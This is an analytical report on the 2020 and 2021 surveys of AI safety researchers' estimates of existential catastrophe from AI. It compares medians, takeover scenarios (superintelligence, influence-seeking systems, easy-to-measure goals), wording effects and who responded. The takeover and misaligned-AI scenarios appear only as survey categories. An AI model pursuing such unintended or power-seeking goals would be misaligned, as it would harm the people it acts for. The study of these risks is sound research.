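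The separate medians for the three takeover scenarios ("Superintelligence", influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals) add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three together 50%. This can happen when respondents favor different scenarios. If three researchers each give 70% to a different takeover scenario and 5% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 5%, yet all three researchers put the total at 80%. The survey's respondents were less divided than that, but many evidently agreed that misaligned AI was a likely cause of catastrophe and disagreed about which kind of misaligned AI it would be.

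"Other" had the highest median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. At least a few were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so the share for AI takeover was probably somewhat more than half. Respondents could give "other" a high probability without having a worked-out alternative, since anyone who doubts that five short descriptions cover all the ways AI could go wrong has good reason to reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of.

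The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. But researchers now thought it no more likely than the rest, and most had lowered their estimate for it since joining the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett therefore wanted people to work out the neglected scenarios in detail and look for new ones. They conceded that researchers might still disagree afterwards, because some attempts to clarify the issues had already failed to produce agreement, but they thought there had been few attempts so far and that much of the easy work remained.

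Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found the near tie surprising. He had expected war and misuse to rank above the more speculative scenarios, if only because people could do terrible things with AI before anyone built a superintelligence. His reasoning is sound for disasters in general but weaker for this question, because few wars, however terrible, would count as existential catastrophes.

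### Disagreement behind the medians

Most respondents thought some scenarios less likely than others, even though the medians were nearly equal. An equal split would have given each of the six options about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. That 64% therefore gave at least 70% in total to the other three options. About half of respondents gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios.

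Researchers also disagreed about which scenarios were unlikely. If they had all given low figures to the same two, those two would have had much lower medians than the rest. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Nobody whose answers add up to 100% can give 70% to two scenarios, so at least five of the 75 respondents must each have strongly favored a different one of the five scenarios.

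To measure the disagreement, the team used the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the individual answers and their mean. For n answers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with mean m, it is

(|x₁ − m| + |x₂ − m| + … + |xₙ − m|) / n.

The deviation was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points for all six options. A deviation would be 13 points if, for example, half of the respondents answered 3% and the other half 29%, because every answer would then be 13 points from the mean of 16%.

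*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* compares these figures with an extreme case. Imagine that the respondents form six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. For any one scenario, a sixth of the respondents then answer 100% and five sixths answer 0%, so the mean is 1/6, or about 17%. The believers are 5/6 away from the mean and everyone else is 1/6 away, which gives a mean absolute deviation of

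(1/6) × (5/6) + (5/6) × (1/6) = 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) = 10/36 ≈ 28%.

If all respondents had given the same answer, the deviation would have been zero. The observed deviation for "Superintelligence" was 13 points, a little under half of the figure for complete polarisation. This is a lot of disagreement among people who worked on the same problem, read the same essays and often knew one another, though the field was far from polarised.

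Three quarters of the answers for "Superintelligence" were 20% or lower, and the middle half lay between 5% and 20%. No other option had a narrower middle half, and for at least one option it was 31 points wide. Most researchers therefore agreed that the best-known scenario was a fairly unlikely form for the catastrophe to take, but a minority gave it a much higher probability.

When the results came out, Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke replied, in the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, that there seemed to be only weak correlations between some of the scenarios. Some negative correlation is inevitable when answers have to add up to 100%, because a high figure for one option leaves less for the others. With six options whose answers vary equally, and with no special connection between any two of them,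 the correlation between each pair is

−1 / (6 − 1) = −0.2.

Clarke's finding is evidence against a simple split between researchers who fear misaligned AI and researchers who fear human wrongdoing. With such a split, people who gave a high figure to one takeover scenario would usually have given high figures to the other two, and war and misuse would also have been clearly positively correlated. Weak correlations don't rule out smaller camps, because six camps that were each certain of a different option would also produce a correlation of −0.2 for every pair of options. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the team had let people estimate scenarios they had hardly thought about.

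The respondents' fields explain only a little of their disagreement. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that respondents in government and policy work were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical work were slightly more worried about failures to solve hard technical problems. He found the graphs hard to read but estimated the gap at roughly 10% versus 15%. Each group may have known its own subject best, or people may have chosen careers based on what already worried them.

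The team also asked respondents how certain they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die). The median was 2, so at least half of the respondents placed themselves below the midpoint. Some of the spread in the answers may therefore be noise. A researcher who gave war 10% and misuse 20% in August might have reversed the two figures in September without learning anything new. The team treated disagreement between researchers and each researcher's own uncertainty as separate reasons for more work on the scenarios, but the uncertainty probably explains part of the disagreement.

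### How likely they thought a catastrophe was

The published summary covers only conditional probabilities, but the team had also asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. Clarke released the answers in early June 2021, shortly before the summary came out.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| With no further safety or governance work by longtermists, effective altruists or rationalists | 25% | 32% |

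Individual answers for the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody chose any of the three options below 0.1%. The median was 10%, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 23%. Since half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or less, the others must have averaged well above 30%.

The median and mean risk estimates for the next 50 years were both about half of the all-time estimates, so these researchers placed roughly half of the risk after 2070.

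For the last question in the table, the team described a hypothetical world in which effective altruists and two overlapping groups, longtermists and rationalists, put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, but everything else stayed the same. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and rationalists belong to a community devoted to better reasoning that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writings.

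On average, respondents expected this work to reduce the risk by 9 percentage points, from 32% to 23%. The medians differ by 15 points, but the means are a better guide to the expected reduction because the difference between two means is also the average of the individual differences, as long as the same people answered both questions. A 9-point reduction would make the work extremely valuable. But many respondents belonged to these groups and were estimating the value of their own careers, and people who thought such work achieved nothing would mostly have chosen other careers.

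### From conditional to unconditional probabilities

For any one respondent, multiplying the two kinds of answer gives the unconditional probability of a scenario. Consider a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and gives the three takeover scenarios half of that:

P(takeover and catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(takeover given catastrophe) = 10% × 50% = 5%.

This researcher estimates a 5% chance that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The chance that it will cause human extinction would be lower, because humans might survive such a catastrophe but have no power.

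The 10% median covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including wars, misuse and futures in which nobody dies, so respondents' estimates for extinction through misaligned AI must have been lower on the whole. Alexander blurred this distinction on Astral Codex Ten when he concluded that most people in the field put the probability of human extinction from unaligned AI at about 10%.

The published figures aren't enough to work out how much lower. The imagined researcher's answers, 10% and 50%, are the group's medians, but the group's median for the combination need not be 5%. Suppose only three people had replied.

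| Respondent | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share for takeover scenarios | Chance of catastrophe through takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The medians of the first two columns of figures are again 10% and 50%, but the median of the last column is 2%, and its mean is about 11%. If the same answers are paired differently, so that A gives takeover 20%, B 50% and C 90%, the results become 0.2%, 5% and 54%, with a median of 5% and a mean of almost 20%. The result therefore depends on whether the most worried people are also the ones who expect a takeover. That seems likely, since people who think alignment is nearly hopeless have reason to give high figures for both, but the team did not publish the paired answers needed to check.

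Some readers tried to derive research and funding priorities from the scenario figures. In 2023 Maxime Riché matched each scenario with a kind of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke advised against this in the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. He wrote that the respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that one kind of work could affect several of them. Better cooperation between states, for instance, might prevent a war and also give developers time to fix a misaligned system.

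Riché replied that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several kinds of work, and that the overlap between the takeover scenarios and the two human-caused ones did not look large. His first point is good, because people without better information have little reason to put all their effort into one scenario. But Clarke's objection about work that affects several scenarios still holds, and it alone makes the "half as important" figure unreliable. The value of a project also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which the team had not asked about.

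### The full paper, and later views

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote a full paper, *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, and circulated it privately. Alexander noted in 2021 that it was not yet public, and it seems never to have been published. The 2021 annual report of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Carlier was head of strategy, has a separate heading for survey papers but lists the 2020 survey only as a forum post, under essays and other public work. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (May 2023) counted the survey as one of only two known surveys of AI safety and governance experts, and still described it in the words of the summary. The entry omits the overall risk estimates and states that the survey was meant to identify the most likely scenarios, "not to estimate the probability of risks".

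Confidentiality made the survey harder to analyse and publish. The team had promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw answers, and *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes their frustration when they later wanted help with the analysis. They also took a long time to agree with the participants on which statistics to publish. Because the raw answers are confidential, nobody outside the team can check how the high and low answers relate to each other.

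Clarke later thought that the team should have asked more open questions and seriously considered interviews, which let both sides check that they mean the same thing. He also suggested something like the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Other researchers have since used both approaches. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a takeover by misaligned AI was the most common account of how an existential disaster could happen. Some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind that account, and some were more concerned about instability, extreme inequality, a gradual loss of human power or the collapse of institutions. In the 2020 survey, most of these concerns would have gone under "other" or, at a stretch, easy-to-measure goals.

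*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts ranked dozens of risks. Those they considered most important included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information. They also judged that several risks would still have at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe after practical countermeasures. These experts came from a broader group than the 2020 respondents and were not choosing among causes of an existential catastrophe, so the two studies' figures are not comparable. In both studies, though, the experts did not settle on a single danger, and harm that people do with AI ranked high among their concerns.

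## The 2021 survey: how likely researchers thought catastrophe was

Bensinger's survey had two probability questions and space for comments. The median answer was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because people had done too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

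### Recipients and respondents

Bensinger received 44 replies from about 117 people, a response rate of 38%. The total is approximate because he relied on others for much of the count, as he explains in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. FHI's representative sent the survey to a fairly large group and thought five to eight of its members might not be the kind of researcher Bensinger wanted. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in a chat channel with 85 members, asked people to reply only if they fitted his description, and guessed how many that was. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory. Errors of this size have little effect on the response rate. If eight of the FHI recipients did not belong on the list, for example, it was 40%.

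Some people received the survey only nine days before it closed, but this doesn't seem to have reduced the number of replies much. Excluding respondents who stated no affiliation, Bensinger found response rates of 28% to 30% whether people received it early or late.

Twenty-seven respondents named their employer. Ten worked at FHI, six at OpenAI, five at MIRI, four at Open Philanthropy and two at CHAI or elsewhere at Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind, although some of the 17 people who left the field blank may have worked there. When asked which kinds of research they had done a lot of, 26 respondents ticked only technical safety research, ten only governance or strategy, two both and six neither.

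One person gave ranges instead of single figures, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. The averages therefore come from the other 43 people. The person who gave ranges found such probabilities useful for choosing which problem to work on, but unhelpful for people already trying to solve it.

### What the two questions meant

In Question 1, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would lose a great deal of its value because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He explained "enough" by asking respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that people put a huge effort into this research. For example, 10,000 top researchers might work together on safety for 200 subjective years as whole-brain emulations (copies of their brains running on computers). They would finish well before anyone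 built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

Such an effort would amount to two million years of individual work. The fifty or so people doing technical safety research full-time in 2020 would have needed 40,000 years to match it. The imagined researchers might still fail, and Bensinger told respondents not to compare our future with one in which God had handed humanity a perfect program.

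In Question 2, he asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing, or not optimising for, what the people deploying them wanted. He had planned to ask only Question 1, but added Question 2 after the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a similar question. Because Question 2 does not depend on whether more research would have helped, someone who expected alignment to fail even after the imagined effort could give a low answer to Question 1 and a high answer to Question 2.

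The table shows how the questions apply to four kinds of catastrophe.

| Example | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI pursues a goal nobody intended, and the imagined research effort would have found a way to prevent this. | yes | yes |
| An AI pursues a goal nobody intended, and research would not have helped, perhaps because its developers would have ignored the findings. | no | yes |
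| AI systems do what governments want and make a war more likely, and the imagined researchers would have found a technical way to keep the peace. | yes | no |
| A dictator uses an obedient AI to rule for ever, and no technical research would have prevented it. | no | no |

Let *a* be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe that the research effort would have prevented, and *b* the probability of one that it would not have prevented. Let *c* be the probability of a catastrophe that the effort would have prevented even though AI systems did what their deployers intended. Then

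Question 1 = a + c

Question 2 = a + b

Question 2 − Question 1 = b − c.

The gap between a respondent's two answers is therefore a minimum for *b*. For example, someone who answered 20% and 90% must have thought there was at least a 70% chance that AI systems would go badly wrong in a way that technical research alone could not have prevented.

Bensinger left "drastically" undefined because he expected most AI catastrophes to destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the exact threshold would rarely matter. One respondent was unsure whether a good future that fell short of what was possible would count. They answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and would have given a lower figure for the destruction of the world alone. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach would be an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term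 only when very little of humanity's potential remains. After readers questioned the wording, Bensinger agreed that he would probably put a number in the question if he ran the survey again.

### Half the answers to Question 2 lay between 15% and 63%

The mean answers were about 0.3 for Question 1 and 0.4 for Question 2, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3. The table breaks the results down by affiliation. Bensinger calculated most of the group figures for Question 2 in a discussion after he published the results, and the rest can be calculated from the anonymised answers.

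| Group | Respondents | Question 1, mean | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| FHI | 10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All who named an organisation other than MIRI | 22 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| No stated affiliation | 16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Everyone who gave single figures | 43 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

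On Question 2, every respondent from MIRI gave a higher figure than every respondent who named another organisation. The lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, and the highest from elsewhere was 63%. Nobody at OpenAI went above 30%. With five people in one group and six in the other, the averages are rough, but a complete separation between MIRI and the 22 other people would be very unlikely if affiliation were unrelated to their answers. The answers don't show why the groups differed. MIRI may have attracted pessimists, or working there may have made people more pessimistic.

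High answers to Question 2 also came from five people who stated no affiliation, not just from people who listed MIRI. All five gave at least 70%, and three gave at least 90%. Some of them may have worked at MIRI and left the field blank.

Respondents from the same organisation also disagreed a lot. On Question 2, six of the ten FHI respondents gave 15% or less and the other four gave 40% or more. The two people from CHAI or Berkeley answered 15% and 63%. Across the whole survey, nine people answered 10% or less and eighteen answered 50% or more, so the median of 30% describes rather few of the respondents well.

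People who had done only technical research were somewhat more worried than people who had done only governance or strategy. On Question 2, the technical group's mean was 42% and its median was 35%, compared with 32% and 17% for the strategy group. Four of the 26 technical researchers gave MIRI as their affiliation and none of the ten strategy researchers did, which explains part of the difference. Without those four, the technical mean falls to 36%. The strategy mean also depends heavily on one answer of 95%.

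Most readers who forecast the results before seeing them expected less pessimism than the survey found. One predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Question 1, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. This reader correctly expected MIRI respondents to give higher estimates, but predicted means of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. The actual means were 70% for MIRI and 19% for people who named other organisations.

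In February 2026, 59 leading people in the field who were due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In 2021, Bensinger set no deadline and asked only about AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether opinion has changed.

### Why people answered as they did

The lowest pair of answers was 1.9% and 2%. The respondent explained that the low figures did not come from doubt that humans would ever build AGI, which this person thought about 94% likely. If AGI is necessary for the catastrophe, the risk given that someone builds it is

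0.02 / 0.94 ≈ 0.021,

or still only about 2%. This respondent evidently expected AGI to arrive and to turn out well, or at least not to fail in the way Bensinger described.

At the other extreme, one respondent answered 98% to Question 1 and 96% to Question 2. This person thought there was a large chance that the people deploying AI would not care what it did, but still counted the result as unintended because even careless deployers would not expect "instant death". Had the respondent not counted it this way, the answer to Question 2 would have been about 85%. The two answers differed slightly because someone might deliberately use AI to save a tiny part of the future's value. The AI would then have done what its deployers wanted, although far more research could have saved much more.

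These two people disagreed about the world. Other respondents gave different figures partly because they read the questions differently.

The largest gap between one respondent's two answers was between 20% and 90%. That respondent thought humanity needed a major effort on many things besides technical research, so enough research would be "necessary but not sufficient". Another respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave three reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever built the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all. Safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, so competition would push developers towards the unsafe ones. Finally, alignment might be impossible. In each case, an AI catastrophe would follow even after the 10,000 researchers had done their work.

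A respondent who answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2 was unsure how to interpret the imagined researchers' role. The respondent would be much more optimistic if the researchers spent 200 years on the problem and then built the first AGI themselves than if they handed a blueprint to somebody else, who might ignore it. The respondent assumed they would hand over a blueprint. If they built the AGI themselves, research would prevent more catastrophes, and the answer to Question 1 would double to about 30%, the same as the answer to Question 2, without any change in the respondent's views about AI.

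Another respondent thought the two answers should be close together, and gave 25% and 30%. They reasoned that a civilisation that could pause AI development and spend centuries on safety would be willing to give up some speed and efficiency, and that this willingness would itself remove most of the danger. This is a reasonable inference about a real civilisation, but Bensinger had asked people to imagine that the research effort caused no other changes to the world, so that they would not credit research with the benefits of a more patient society.

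Twenty-nine people gave a higher figure for Question 2 than for Question 1, nine gave the same figure for both, and five gave a lower figure for Question 2. One of those five, who answered 10% to Question 1 and 5% to Question 2, reasoned that a massive research programme might also solve problems other than misalignment, for example by finding technical ways to prevent a nuclear war or help people resist an authoritarian government. The loss from not having such a programme could therefore be greater than the loss from misaligned AI.

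The wording mattered most for a respondent who answered 10% and 50%. The 50% included futures in which nobody ever develops advanced AI, because humanity might need it to get close to the best possible future. If this person had counted only harm from misaligned systems, the 50% would have been about 15%, which would have moved them from the more worried half of the respondents to the less worried half.

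Many respondents also warned that their figures were unstable. One had spent about three minutes on the answers, though many days on related issues. Another, who gave 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily shift them by tens of percentage points. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" in a newsletter two weeks after the results came out (Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*), and asked readers not to cite the survey with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The respondents' comments support his warning about the exact figures. But different interpretations can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 2% and 96%, since both of those respondents explained what they were counting and neither described an adjustment close to that size.

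### Bensinger's failed prediction

Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Shah had offered to bet against this in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Shah thought the claim had also been false in 2017, but was less confident about that.

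To test the prediction, Bensinger used Question 1, which was close to his original wording, and counted only people who named one of the five organisations and had done technical or strategy research. Of these 19 people, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. He described 58% as "a far cry" from his prediction. He suspected that the field had changed since 2017, but he also thought the result was a reason to doubt his original claim and that he should have been less confident when he repeated it.

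A confidence interval shows how far a result from a small sample might differ from the true figure by chance. If a share p of n people meets a condition, the Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples, gives the interval

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 11/19 and n = 19, this is about 0.566 ± 0.203, or 36% to 77%. Bensinger's 80% lies just outside the interval. If exactly 80% of researchers had really seen a risk above 10%, a random sample of 19 would have included 11 or fewer of them only about 2% of the time.

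The evidence against Bensinger's prediction is weaker if he meant only technical researchers, which is a natural reading of "AI safety researchers". The interval for 10 of 15 runs from about 42% to 85%, which includes 80%. Even if Bensinger had been right, a random sample of 15 would produce a result this low about one time in six.

Both calculations treat the respondents as a random sample, but they were volunteers, and the formula ignores any difference between them and the people who didn't respond. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals suggest. The sample is good enough to show that opinion at these organisations was divided, and it makes a majority as large as 80% doubtful. It can't show whether most researchers there saw a risk above 10%, because the interval for the 19 extends well to both sides of 50%.

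The exact threshold also made a great difference. Five of the eight people who didn't exceed it had answered exactly 10%, a round number that people often choose when they are unsure. If Bensinger had predicted answers of "10% or more", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met the condition and he would have been right. Most of this group therefore thought the risk was substantial, but anyone who had taken his prediction to mean that nearly all specialists put the risk well above 10% would still have been badly wrong.

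On Question 2, 15 of the same 19 people (79%) answered above 10%, which is also close to the threshold in his prediction. But this isn't a fair test of the prediction, because he specified a failure to solve technical problems, and answers to Question 2 could include failures that technical work would not have prevented.

Five of the 11 people who met the original condition were from MIRI. Of the 14 respondents from outside MIRI, six (43%) put the risk above 10%. Before the survey, Carlsmith had told Bensinger that Bensinger's description of opinion outside MIRI conflicted with what he had gathered himself, partly by consulting specialists. Carlsmith had also asked for more public data. The survey supports Carlsmith on this point, but 14 people is a small sample.

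The survey gives less support to Carlsmith's own estimate of about 5%. Of the 22 people who named an organisation other than MIRI, only two gave 6% or less on Question 2. Carlsmith's figure should be lower than an answer to Question 2 because that question, unlike his estimate, has no deadline and is not limited to AI systems that seek power. He was also unsure of his estimate and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. Still, most of the specialists who replied to Bensinger gave figures well above 5%, which supports his complaint about low published estimates.

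## Why the two surveys gave different numbers, and how far to trust them

The results look the wrong way round. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including wars and misuse, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Nine months later, Bensinger's Question 2 covered only catastrophes in which AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them want, yet the median was 30% and the mean was 40%. If every event of type A is also an event of type B, then

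P(A) ≤ P(B),

so a consistent person who answered both questions should have given Bensinger the lower figure. Some people may well have answered both, since four organisations were on both lists, but the published data don't identify them.

Clarke raised the gap in the discussion below Bensinger's results and attributed it to a combination of wording, chance and Bensinger's connection with MIRI. Bensinger suspected that the two teams had contacted rather different people, and he also criticised the 2020 questionnaire's list of answers. The published figures allow a rough check on several of these explanations.

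### Chance, wording and the list of answers

Small samples vary, but chance is unlikely to account for a gap of 17 percentage points between the means. The standard error of the difference between two means is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation of each group's answers and n is the number of people in it. For answers between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches that limit only if everyone answers either 0% or 100%. Even with this impossible degree of polarisation in both groups, the standard error would be about 9 points and the gap nearly two standard errors. A more realistic standard deviation of 30 points in each group makes the gap about three standard errors, which chance would produce only a few times in a thousand. The calculation treats both groups as random samples, so it leaves room for explanations based on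 who took part.

Clarke thought the wording might matter in two ways. Bensinger's phrase about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been was intended to mean roughly the same as "existential catastrophe", but it sounds like something that could happen more easily. Some of the 2020 respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the survey defined it, because people often skip definitions.

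A much larger survey shows how wording can produce inconsistent estimates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned AI researchers one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Researchers asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause this gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others, asked for the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause it, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, although their question covered fewer cases. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong may make it easier to imagine. Bensinger named one and the 2020 team did not, so the same effect could have contributed to the gap between their results. But the effect on the mean was only about 3 points. The median doubled partly because so many people answer with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion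 can move it from 5% to 10%.

The 2020 respondents also chose from a list, whereas respondents to Bensinger's survey could write any number. The list had 33 options, with 14 below 10% and only two (95% and 100%) above 90%. Bensinger argued that offering so many fine distinctions at the low end made low answers seem normal. He also had to scroll down three pages to see options as high as 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

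The middle option on the list was 20%, so a respondent who took the middle of the list as a typical opinion would have started from 20% rather than 50%. The median answer was two places lower, at 10%. This fits Bensinger's suspicion, but 10% was also a popular answer in his own survey, which didn't show respondents a list. The three options below 0.1% can't have had much influence, since nobody chose them.

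Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, discusses a far larger effect of this kind in *FAQ* (2025). In 2023 Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than answers to an ordinary question. Grace knows of only one such result and doubts that it would hold up widely. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI don't give lower figures than people who haven't, as they presumably would if a little reflection on rare events were enough to change their minds. The 2020 questionnaire had a list of percentages rather than lightning examples, which is a much milder prompt. The list probably lowered the answers somewhat, but nobody tested the same people, or two random halves of one group, with and without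 it.

### Who received the questions and who answered

Bensinger had expected the differences between the two lists of organisations to matter more than MIRI alone. Many of the policy institutes and small groups that only the 2020 team contacted did not focus mainly on advanced AI. The two teams also used different criteria for choosing individuals. Bensinger guessed that his survey had reached more people who worked on alignment but rarely made forecasts. He thought the 2020 survey might have reached more people who had spent a day on a careful estimate but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

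The companies on Bensinger's list did not raise his figures. Respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of only 21% on Question 2, and nobody named DeepMind as an employer. The remaining respondents who named an organisation other than MIRI came from FHI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI, all of which were also on the 2020 list. Their mean was

(22 × 0.278 − 6 × 0.207) / 16 ≈ 0.30.

The difference in who was invited can explain much of the gap only if people at the extra organisations on the 2020 list gave low answers. That is plausible, since researchers who think AI is very likely to destroy the future have a strong reason to work on AI rather than on pandemics. But the 2020 team didn't publish the overall risk estimates by employer, so nobody outside the team can check.

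MIRI's staff were more pessimistic than everyone else, and they made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents. In 2021, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI (19%), compared with 1 of 43 in 2020 (2%). Taking those five out of the 2021 results gives a mean for Question 2 of

(43 × 0.401 − 5 × 0.80) / 38 ≈ 0.35.

This narrows the 17-point gap between the surveys by about 5 points. The median moves by at most 4 points, to between 26% and 30%.

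Some of the people who left the employer field blank may also have worked at MIRI. Five of them gave 70% or more on Question 2. If all five worked at MIRI, which is a generous assumption, removing them as well would lower the mean to about 27%. That is still higher than the 2020 mean, even though the 2020 mean covered more kinds of catastrophe and included every high answer. The 2020 survey also had 32 respondents whose employers were unknown, so MIRI's true share there may have been higher than 2%. MIRI's presence therefore explains part of the gap, probably about a third and certainly not all of it.

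The high share of MIRI staff came mostly from the invitations. Bensinger noted that 17 of his roughly 117 recipients worked there (15%), not far from the 19% among named respondents. But people at every organisation could decide whether to reply, and about 62% of his recipients did not, compared with 44% in 2020. If the 74 people who gave Bensinger no usable figure would have answered 13% on average, the mean for his whole list would have been

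(43 × 0.401 + 74 × 0.13) / 117 ≈ 0.23,

the same as the 2020 mean. Nobody knows what they would have answered. Bensinger did notice that respondents with high estimates left many more substantial comments than those with low ones. If pessimists were readier to write comments, they may also have been readier to fill in the survey at all.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far a self-selected audience can differ from a broader group. Before a Harvard University event on AI existential risk, the organisers asked attendees a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with AI Impacts' median of 5%. The two studies also differed in date, wording and answer format, so self-selection is not the only cause of the gap.

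Bensinger could have influenced the answers. He had argued in public that low estimates were wrong, and he warned that people who had followed the discussion might have anchored on his figures or wanted to please him. Clarke agreed. The closest thing to a test is from 2022, when Grace sent out invitations with various combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, FHI, AI Impacts and MIRI, and got response rates of 8–9% for all the logos. This was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed too, and it measured only whether people replied. Many of the recipients had also probably never heard of MIRI, whereas Bensinger was writing to people who knew MIRI's views well and in some cases knew him.

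Social pressure could have worked in the opposite direction in 2020. One respondent recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to something that "reputable" effective altruists would probably put at 10%, because it might make the community look weird. This person gave the high figure anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

No single explanation seems big enough to account for the gap. Wording, the answer list, MIRI's share and the selection of respondents all plausibly contributed, and a few percentage points from each would be enough to produce it. Neither figure can therefore be called the field's estimate of the risk. The 2020 median may be too low because of the answer list, and the 2021 median is probably too high because of who answered and who ran the survey.

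### Flaws that no comparison can remove

Both surveys were vague about how large a loss of future value they were asking about. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe, while one reader could imagine some longtermists seeing a future with 90% of the possible value as basically a win. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy almost everything of value and a further 20% chance that it will make humanity lose a fifth of the future's possible value. The same beliefs give an answer of 30% by Bensinger's standard and 10% by a stricter one, such as Ord's. These happen to be the medians of the two surveys.

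After a reader quoted Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, Bensinger wrote that it was perhaps good that he had left his own, looser one out of the questionnaire. He then looked up Bostrom's work and concluded that Bostrom's idea was similar to Ord's, but he still found his own a bit more useful. One reader suggested asking for the probability of losing 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the future's value. If the answers were nearly equal, the vagueness of the term would be harmless.

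A looser definition of catastrophe gives very different results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. In late 2025, the experts in that study judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if nothing changed.

The 2020 definition was also ambiguous, because it covered disasters that a helpful AI would have prevented if people had built one in time. When a reader pointed this out, the team replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions, but they guessed that few respondents had thought of them. Another reader objected that a single figure for harm from too much AI and too little AI doesn't help anyone decide what to do, since one danger calls for restraint and the other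 for more development. The team answered that they had wanted to know what might go wrong, not how to prevent it. If many respondents did include harm from too little AI, the 2020 figure for harm from AI itself would be lower than 10%, and the gap between the surveys would be harder to explain.

Overlap between the five scenarios affects the conditional probabilities more than the overall risk. Several respondents told the team that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Two people who expected the same chain of events could therefore have assigned it to different scenarios, and the team would have recorded a disagreement.

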